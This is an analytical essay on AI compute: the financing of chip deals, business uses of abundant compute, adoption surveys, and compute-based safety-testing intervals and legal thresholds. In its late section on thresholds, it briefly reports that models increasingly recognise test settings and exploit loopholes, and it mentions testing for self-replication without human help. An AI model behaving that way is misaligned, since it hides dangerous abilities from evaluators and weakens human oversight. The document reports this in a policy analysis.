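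In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for another set of Broadcom's chips, with deliveries from 2027. The deal was larger than the previous one but not cheaper. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Hock Tan, saying the deal proves capital is available. The figures partly support his claim, though he was selling the chips.

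| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total financing | $34.5 billion | $63 billion |
| Debt with Broadcom's support | $30 billion | About $43.5 billion |
| Debt without it | $4.5 billion | About $19.5 billion |
| Share without it | 13% | 31% |
| Return on debt without it | 8.5% | More than 10% offered |

Investors provided about four times as much money without a guarantee, which suggests that they had become more willing to rely on Anthropic itself, though they also wanted a higher return. The last figure comes from *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026), which describes the offer a week before the deal closed. That figure is a total return, so it isn't strictly comparable with an interest rate.

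Higher interest alone wouldn't stop a company with Anthropic's margins. Repaying $63 billion in equal yearly instalments over five years costs about $15.0 billion a year at 6% and $16.2 billion at 9%, so three extra percentage points raise the yearly payment by only 8%. The greater danger is that lenders reach their limit on AI debt and refuse to lend more at any normal rate.

According to 董 (2026), in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, some banks considered pulling out of October's deal because they thought it paid too little for the risk. Tan kept them in over a final weekend of negotiations by agreeing to higher rates and stronger protection against losses. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will make up any gap between what the racks sell for and 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount. Many banks still held AI loans from earlier deals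 that they had been unable to sell. AI companies and their suppliers had already raised more than $455 billion that year.

Weaker borrowers were having more trouble. Morgan Stanley roughly doubled the yield on a bond of about $300 million for a Lambda data centre in Kansas City and still found few buyers. Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. The Lambda bond suggests that he was partly right about the smaller companies, but the $63 billion deal a day later showed that he had exaggerated, and his company SpaceX competes with the companies he was describing. Nick Robbins of the cloud company CoreWeave has said that markets will always finance building for customers with strong credit. If so, building is limited by the credit of the few companies strong enough to act as customers or guarantors.

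The size of the plans makes this a serious constraint. Newsquawk cites an estimate that Broadcom's 20 GW platform could involve $700 billion of chip purchases. The two deals in 2026 covered about $98 billion. Financing the rest by the end of 2028 would take nearly ten more deals the size of October's, or about one every twelve weeks. If Broadcom kept guaranteeing the same share as in June, its guarantees would total about $580 billion. It would not owe all of that at once, because Anthropic and others would be paying off the earlier leases.

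Epoch AI's view still fits what happened in 2026, when Anthropic got the money it asked for. By 2027 or 2028, financing could well start to slow growth, probably for smaller cloud companies before the leading labs. The banks in October's deal plan to pass on half of their loans by selling about $21 billion of bonds, as early as the first quarter of 2027. They have already capped the interest the borrower pays, so if market rates rise before the sale, they may have to sell at a loss or keep the loans. Either outcome would leave them less able to fund the next deal.

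## What other businesses could do with a thousand times more compute

Most businesses will never order a data centre. They rent computing power or pay AI companies for finished services, so a thousandfold increase in compute reaches them as lower prices and better software. Consultants still tell them to plan for it. Candelon, Azhar and colleagues (2024), in *How your business can make the most of abundant computing power*, asked executives: "What would you do with 1000x more computing power?" The article came out of a joint project between the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Exponential View, a technology research firm. It suggests looking for answers in three parts of the business:

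1. **What the company offers.** More compute could let it tailor a product to each customer.
2. **How it makes and delivers the product.** Managers should look for projects that seem outlandish today. The article's example is an insurer that builds a "digital twin" of the Earth, a detailed simulation for forecasting atmospheric and geological risks.
3. **How it gets paid.** Strong models and frequent data could help it set better prices.

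Unlike Kokotajlo in his thought experiment, Candelon and colleagues don't estimate how much compute their example would need or what it would earn. Their question is a good way to start a meeting, but firms would still need to work out what each answer would cost.

The article also gives compute too much credit for past successes. It attributes Moderna's rapid development of a Covid-19 vaccine to compute and AI, but Moderna settled on the design within days in January 2020 and spent most of the year on trials, manufacturing and authorization. Those stages were fast largely because they overlapped and the US government carried much of the financial risk.

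### The forecast of abundant computing power

The advice depends on a forecast from the same project. Azhar, Candelon and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI’s Impact on Computing Power*, estimated that running generative AI would use about 34% of the world's data-centre computing power for AI in 2028. They chose high figures for demand and moderate ones for supply, to see whether even rapid adoption would cause a shortage. (Their rounded totals, 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP of demand and 4 × 10³⁰ of supply, would give 50%.)

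Most of the demand comes from AI agents. Each employee of a business that uses generative AI has one automated workflow a day, which takes 2 million tokens by 2028. The model uses 3 trillion parameters for each token, at 2 FLOP per parameter, so one workflow takes 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. About 450 million employees with one workflow a day would account for the full 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Azhar and colleagues call the number of tokens their greatest uncertainty. At 6 million tokens per workflow, generative AI would need nearly all of the supply. But 3 trillion parameters may be too many, since they estimate that GPT-4 used only about 277 billion per token. The result could therefore be several times too high or too low.

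The supply forecast is holding up well. The forecast supply equals about 130 million H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and growth of 2.5× a year would bring that to about 150 million by mid-2028.

Customers still ran short of compute. BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets*, from July 2026, reports that only 1% of data-centre space was vacant and that customers had reserved 92% of new capacity. The price of renting an H100 rose from $1.96 an hour in late 2025 to $2.64 in April 2026, although the chip was four years old. That month Anthropic began moving business customers from flat subscriptions to $20 per user plus a charge for every token. BCG advises large users to protect themselves against price rises.

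The forecast is for 2028, so it can't be checked yet. Even if generative AI uses only a third of the supply, computing power may not be easy to get, because the forecast leaves out training and research, which took almost three-quarters of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026. Companies also reserve chips they barely use, so there can be a shortage while many chips sit idle. BCG cites an estimate that some corporate clusters run at only 5% of capacity.

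Prices then fell. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in late 2026. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) reports that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30–40% within weeks. New US export controls had left more chips on the American market, while costly financing and construction delays had reduced AI companies' demand. Elon Musk confirmed that SpaceX had cut its prices for small clusters but said large ones were still getting more expensive. A business that signed a five-year contract in the summer to escape the shortage may already be overpaying.

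### How much more detail a simulation gets

The insurer's digital twin shows why a multiple of compute doesn't translate directly into a business result. A weather simulation divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how conditions in each box change over a short time step. Halving the width of the boxes in all three dimensions gives eight times as many boxes. The time steps also have to be half as long, or the calculation becomes unstable. Twice the detail therefore takes 16 times the compute, and the gain in detail is the fourth root of the increase in compute:

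1,000^(1/4) ≈ 5.6

| Increase in compute | Gain in detail | Width of a box that was 10 km wide |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 5.6 km |
| 1,000× | 5.6× | 1.8 km |
| 1,000,000× | 32× | 320 m |
| 1,000,000,000,000× | 1,000× | 10 m |

Even a trillion times more compute would not let a global simulation show which side of a street floods. An insurer can instead simulate one city in fine detail and the rest of the world coarsely, but it then has to choose which places get that detail.

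More detail also brings only modest gains in accuracy. If the trend that Thompson and colleagues found continues, 1,000 times more compute would make three-day temperature forecasts about 1°F more accurate. Faster computers alone wouldn't achieve even that. Thompson says in Zewe (2022), *Q&A*, that forecasters had to keep redesigning their algorithms to use machines 10 or 100 times more powerful.

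The insurer could instead keep the same detail and simulate more years. If it wanted to estimate how often losses exceed a level expected once in 200 years, 10,000 simulated years would contain about 50 such losses, giving a sampling error of about 14% (1/√50). With 10 million simulated years, the error would fall below 0.5%.

But the simulation also needs an estimate of how often severe storms occur. If the historical record contains only 20 comparable storms, their frequency is uncertain by about 22%, and rerunning the model doesn't reduce that uncertainty. More compute therefore cuts the combined error only from 26% to 22%. Better physics might help a little, but the insurer mainly lacks data.

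Other businesses are limited by time. If a drug takes ten years to reach patients and computation accounts for one of them, unlimited compute saves at most a year, because the company still has to run trials, satisfy regulators and find staff who can use the results.

### Prices and abilities instead of FLOP

A business that buys AI services can see their prices and abilities but can't easily tell how much compute they use. The price of a given level of ability has kept falling. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in 2023, and Vontobel's *Open vs. closed models* puts comparable models at well under a dollar today.

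Cheaper tokens help with tasks that AI can already do well. A company that wants to summarize every customer call can wait for the price to fall. But if today's models make too many mistakes when they work on a company's contracts, the company needs a better model, even if the current ones become a thousand times cheaper.

Lower AI prices also save little where AI is a small part of the total cost. If an insurance claim costs $10 to handle, $0.50 for AI and $9.50 for staff, making the AI 1,000 times cheaper saves less than 5%. The larger saving would come from AI reliable enough that staff could spend less time checking its work.

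The 1000× question is therefore more useful when the company asks which tasks it would take on if AI cost a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth as much, and which tasks would need a better model at any price.

### How the Department of Energy planned for exascale

The US Department of Energy had already examined more carefully what scientists could do with 1,000 times more compute. In 2008 one of its supercomputers became the first to pass 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Around that time, the department held a series of workshops on *exascale* machines, which would be a thousand times faster. Specialists in climate, fusion, nuclear energy, biology and other fields described the problems such a machine could help solve and the obstacles that speed alone wouldn't remove.

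The department's Exascale Computing Project, which ran from 2016 to 2024, set measurable targets for many of these ambitions. Each team in one group of applications chose a measure of useful scientific work and aimed for at least 50 times what existing machines could do. The project spent about $1.8 billion, mainly on software and research, and the department paid for the supercomputers separately.

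| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| An exascale machine by about 2018 | Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in May 2022 |
| Power use of about 20 megawatts | About 21 megawatts |
| At least 50 times more useful work | About 500 times for WarpX, which simulates particle accelerators |
| A global atmosphere model fine enough to represent large storm clouds directly | A model with a 3.25 km grid that simulates about 1.26 years per day |

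Frontier came about four years late but nearly met its power target. It was only 60–80 times as fast as the machines it was compared with, so much of WarpX's improvement must have come from better software. The atmosphere model was an advance, but simulating a century would take Frontier about 80 days, which makes running many versions of the future climate impractical.

The broader hopes for cleaner energy and better materials are harder to judge. A faster simulation of a reactor doesn't show how much sooner anyone will build the reactor, or at what cost.

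Businesses can copy the method at a much smaller scale. The insurer could ask its flood and storm modellers what limits them, choose a measure such as the error in predicted losses, and set aside money for software and data. If nobody can name a measure that more compute would improve, the company probably shouldn't buy more compute.

### How quickly businesses are adopting AI

Estimates of how many businesses use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mostly because they measure different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, more than a third of them at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp, which handles companies' spending, counts the businesses in its sample that paid for an AI product in a given month.

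The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) takes Ramp's figure to mean that more than half of all businesses pay for AI. That goes too far because Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of businesses. However, Ramp's data may also undercount AI use, since they miss free tools and AI built into other software.

The US Census Bureau asks a much broader range of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the answers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides a fourth estimate, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia.

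| Estimate | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Regular use in at least one part of the organization | Nearly 90% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, published February 2026 | Active use by the firm | 69% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Census Bureau, September–October 2026 | Any use in the past two weeks | 24.6% |

The Census figure is the best guide to US businesses as a whole, most of which are small. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates from the same survey that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. According to the St. Louis Fed, industry matters even more than size, with software and publishing near the top for AI use and hotels and restaurants at the bottom.

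The case that adoption is fast starts with the Census figure, which rose by more than seven percentage points in under a year, from 17.3% in November 2025. At that pace, half of US businesses would use AI by late 2029. The survey began asking about "Super Intelligence" in October 2026, after an executive order changed the government's wording, so later answers may not be comparable.

Azhar and colleagues assumed that 20% of smaller businesses and 30% of large ones worldwide would use generative AI substantially by 2028, which they considered an aggressive assumption. By October 2026, at least 21% of US firms in every size group and over 40% of the largest were using some form of AI. The assumption no longer looks aggressive, although using some form of AI is a looser standard than substantial use and the US is probably ahead of the world average.

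Spending has grown much faster than the number of users. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose almost sevenfold in the first nine months of 2026, while the share of US businesses using AI rose by about 40% in eleven months. Anthropic won customers from rivals, but much of its revenue growth probably came from businesses using AI more heavily. The number of users is therefore a poor predictor of how much compute they will want.

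The argument that adoption is slow rests on AI's limited results so far. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 95.7% of businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment, a slightly higher share than two years earlier.

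Those answers date from before most of the growth in 2026, so they may understate what AI does for businesses now. Still, the two views mostly describe different stages. Many firms have bought AI quickly, but few had reorganized enough work around it by early 2026 to notice a difference. Lack of compute was probably not the main obstacle for most of them.

### Plans that work in several futures

BCG's *The Era of Token Based Competition Is Here* (2026) describes managers who have to plan next year's AI spending without knowing how token use or costs will change.

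*Scenario planning*, which the oil company Shell made famous in the 1970s, is one way to prepare. Managers describe a few plausible futures that differ in important ways and work out how the company would fare in each. *Robust decision making*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, extends this with computer models:

1. List several possible plans.
2. Calculate how each would do under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
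3. Find the conditions in which a promising plan fails.
4. Change the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again.

The aim is a plan that does acceptably in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment as relatively robust signals, and forecasts of specific dates or economic effects as weak ones. A business can therefore be fairly confident that it will have more compute, and when testing its plan should mainly vary its assumptions about how much that compute will be worth.

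Suppose the insurer is deciding whether to build a finer storm simulation. If the simulation helps the insurer price risk better, it brings in $100 million over five years, or $80 million if the insurer starts a year late.

- **Build now:** the insurer spends $20 million on staff and $40 million on a five-year compute contract.
- **Pilot first:** it spends $5 million on a trial in one region. If the trial succeeds, it spends $20 million on staff and rents compute at the market price, which comes to $10 million if compute is cheap and $50 million if it is expensive.
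- **Pilot with a price cap:** it also pays $10 million at the start for the right to buy the compute for no more than $25 million.

A plan's *regret* in a given future is how far it falls short of the best plan for that future. The last row of the table gives each plan's largest regret.

| Profit over five years ($ million) | Do nothing | Build now | Pilot first | Pilot with a price cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
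| Simulation helps, compute is cheap | 0 | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| Simulation helps, compute is expensive | 0 | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| Simulation doesn't help | 0 | −60 | −5 | −15 |
| Largest regret | 45 | 60 | 35 | 20 |

Building now does well if the simulation helps but loses $60 million if the simulation doesn't. The pilot avoids that loss, but it does less well if the simulation works and compute is expensive. The price cap reduces that problem, though the insurer pays for the cap even if it turns out not to need it. BCG reports that futures contracts for chip rents are beginning to appear, but buyers and sellers don't yet agree on a benchmark price, so the insurer might have to negotiate the cap directly with a cloud company.

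The insurer could also make its compute bill less sensitive to prices. BCG suggests separating work that has to run at any price from work that can wait. The insurer might fix the price of the simulations it needs during hurricane season and run its research whenever compute is cheap.

The example also shows that the insurer most needs to find out whether the simulation will help. If cheap and expensive compute are equally likely, the insurer needs to be at least 79% sure that it will help for building now to earn more on average than the pilot without a cap. A $5 million pilot might reveal whether the simulation will help, but a better forecast of compute prices would not.

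## Safety tests and legal thresholds tied to compute

A model trained with far more compute than its predecessors might have dangerous abilities that nobody has tested for, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers need a rule for when to test again, and lawmakers need one for which models to regulate. Both groups initially based these rules on the amount of compute used in training.

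### The first testing intervals

In 2023 and 2024, three leading developers promised to repeat their dangerous-capability tests whenever effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more FLOP, grew by a fixed factor. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the factor at 2 and added tests after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic chose 4. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz preferred OpenAI's factor to Anthropic's. Google DeepMind aimed for 6 in its first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024).

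The time between tests depends on how fast effective compute grows:

months between tests = 12 × ln(testing factor) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

| Test after growth of | At 15× a year | At 30× a year | At 225× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.1 months | 2.4 months | 1.5 months |
| 4× | 6.1 months | 4.9 months | 3.1 months |
| 6× | 7.9 months | 6.3 months | 4.0 months |

The first column is close to the recent rate of about 14× a year. The second uses Epoch AI's higher estimate of the gain from better methods. The third shows the annual rate if AI doubled the pace of progress, so that two years of 15× growth happened in one.

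The factor also determines how often a developer tests a model during training. Suppose a 100-day run will use ten times as much compute as the last model the developer tested, with the same methods. The new model reaches the old one's total on day 10. With a factor of 2, the developer tests it on days 20, 40 and 80. With a factor of 4 it tests only on day 40, and with a factor of 6 only on day 60, so the model could change a lot before the developer tests it again.

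### How early a test has to give warning

A developer that waits for clear evidence of a dangerous ability may find it too late, because the ability could have appeared just after the previous test. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) therefore planned to look for warning signs, and to pause training if a model was about to outgrow the security protecting it. The warning has to come early enough to cover both the gap between tests and the time it takes to react:

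safety margin ≥ growth between tests × growth while the developer tests and responds

Anthropic's margin was a 6× increase in effective compute. With tests every 4×, that left a factor of 1.5 for testing and responding, or about 1.8 months if effective compute grows 15× a year. This is probably long enough to run the tests and stop training, but not to build much better security. If new safeguards took six months and training continued in the meantime, effective compute would grow another 3.9×. To cover that, the margin would have to be about 15× with tests every 4×, or about 8× with tests every 2×.

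Turning a margin into a test score requires a forecast. One of Anthropic's danger signs was a 50% success rate on tasks related to surviving and replicating without human help. If success followed the formula OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's coding performance, −ln(success rate) would fall as a power of compute.

1. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln(success rate), a model that will reach 50% scores 30% with a sixth of the compute. The developer should treat 30% as the warning.
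2. If each tenfold increase cuts it to a quarter, the same model scores only 13% at that point, so the warning should come at 13%.
3. A developer that expects the first curve but gets the second will set the alarm at 30%. By then the model needs only 2.5× more compute to reach 50%, which is less than the gap between tests.

Anthropic ran into this difficulty within a year. Its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review. In one area of risk, the company had not designed its tests to establish the 6× margin because its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later.

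The same review describes a smaller problem with deadlines. Anthropic had also promised tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. It finished one round three days late, then extended the interval to six months so that its staff would not rush the work. The extra time may well produce better tests, but at a growth rate of 15× a year, effective compute grows 3.9× between tests instead of 2×.

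### Why developers moved away from compute intervals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer contains the 2× rule, and its change log doesn't list the removal. OpenAI now tests every frontier model it plans to release. It also tests updates that bring unexpectedly large gains and AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only its own staff will use the agents. It can test a model partway through training if forecasts suggest a severe risk before release.

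OpenAI says it tests more often because reasoning methods let it improve models more frequently, sometimes "without major new training runs" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It therefore built automated tests that it can run on every such model, and checks them with slower expert studies.

A rule based on FLOP alone could miss a model like DeepSeek's R1, which improved a lot with little extra training. Effective compute is meant to include such gains, but a developer has to test the model to measure them, so it can't use effective compute to decide whether testing is necessary.

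Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

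At 15× a year, effective compute grows about 2× in three months and 3.9× in six, so the new schedule is about as tight as the old intervals. But the schedule is fixed, so if growth sped up to 225× a year, effective compute would grow 15× in six months. The extra analyses are meant for that situation, and they depend on Anthropic's judgement of what counts as significant.

The policy still uses effective compute to measure how fast AI is improving. Anthropic will consider a danger threshold crossed if AI research plausibly doubles the rate of progress. In its example, a normal year brings 3× more compute and 3× better algorithms, or 9× more effective compute overall. Doubling that rate would mean 81× (9 × 9) in a year.

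Tests of ability can also leave it unclear whether a model has passed a threshold, which Anthropic (2026) gave as one reason for its rewrite. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

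Anthropic also concluded that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting a model from the most capable governments. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency and prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but warns that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both concerns seem justified. An outsider with an estimate of training compute could roughly check whether a company had skipped a 4× test, but can't check a private judgement that a model isn't "significantly more capable".

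Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision also dropped the multiple and promised regular testing of its most powerful models.

OpenAI has since returned to an idea from its 2023 draft of examining models during training as well as before release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI would extend its framework across training and deployment, and that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means that, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI based this classification on tests of the model's abilities, not on the size of the training run.

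### Fixed lines in the law

Lawmakers still use compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP.

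When the EU adopted its law in 2024, few models were above its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a model with that much compute takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, which costs about $14 million at $2 an hour. Reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is 94 times the EU threshold and 9.4 times the American one.

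Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI extrapolated the size of the largest training run, then assumed that other models' compute would be distributed relative to that run roughly as it has been since 2010, and counted how many models would exceed the threshold.

| Notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Slow investment | Trends continue | Investment boom |
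|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The middle projection also has more than 100 models above 10²⁷ FLOP by 2030. The first model above 10²⁸ FLOP arrives in 2028 if trends continue, in 2027 in a boom, and in 2029 if investment stalls.

The assumptions behind the middle projection also give a rough range for how many models could exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by 2030. Epoch AI expects about 60–70 notable models with known compute in 2025 and growth of 18% a year, for a total of 440 to 510 from 2025 to 2029. The number above the threshold should therefore be between 235 and about 500. Regulators could face many more, because Epoch AI leaves out most smaller models. It estimates that the full number could easily be four times as high for thresholds far below the frontier, and by 2030 the EU's threshold would be several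 orders of magnitude below the frontier. That would mean roughly 1,000 to 2,000 models.

The number of models now above 10²⁶ is uncertain. Public estimates put Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra above that threshold, but many leading models have no public estimate, so a count of models known to exceed it could fall well short of the projected 30 even if the projection were right.

#### Should the line rise or fall?

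Epoch AI concludes that regulators will need either more staff or a threshold that rises over time. One option is to regulate only models trained with more than a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. If past trends continue, this rule would cover about 11 notable models in 2030, with a range of 3 to 56 across the scenarios.

Better algorithms, by contrast, are a reason to lower the threshold. If algorithms become 2.8× to 6× more efficient each year, a model trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 could match one that would have needed 13 to 88 times as much compute in mid-2024. If lawmakers thought models at the 2024 threshold were dangerous enough to examine, they should now examine some models well below it.

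Whether a law should raise or lower its compute threshold over time depends on its purpose, because a single threshold can't both focus on the newest and least understood models and track a fixed level of danger. Raising the threshold keeps the focus on new models and the workload manageable. Tracking a fixed level of danger requires lowering it, which soon brings in models that many small companies can afford to train.

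### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate a model's total training compute before training starts, but can't test its abilities until there is a model to test. The developer can therefore schedule tests and prepare safeguards in advance, and a regulator can ask for the plans.

The amount of compute used to train a model also doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognize test settings and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

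Outsiders are less able to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. If their estimate for GPT-6 Astra could be wrong by a factor of 10, as with Epoch AI's weaker sources, they couldn't be sure that even this model had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold therefore works best when the law requires developers to disclose their own figures.

The main argument against compute thresholds is that models increasingly improve after their initial training, as Bengio and colleagues note. The EU and California count the compute a developer uses for reinforcement learning, but an addition as small as R1's would rarely push a model over a threshold. Neither counts the compute that customers use to run a finished model. Even within one company, a model trained with more compute can be less capable than another, as with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

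These objections rule out compute as a measure of danger, but regulators can still use it to decide which developers to question first. The EU's law allows some correction, since the Commission can add models below the threshold and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. California's law also considers revenue, and applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million a year.

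Anthropic would go further and have independent bodies decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough. One analysis could cover a group of similar models, which would help if hundreds of them exceed the threshold. These bodies would still need a simple way to choose which developers to examine, and training compute is the obvious measure to start with.

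For now, OpenAI uses both approaches. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to comply with the laws in California and the EU, and this framework depends on the compute thresholds in those laws. The company makes its own decisions about the most serious risks under its Preparedness Framework, which does not depend on those thresholds.
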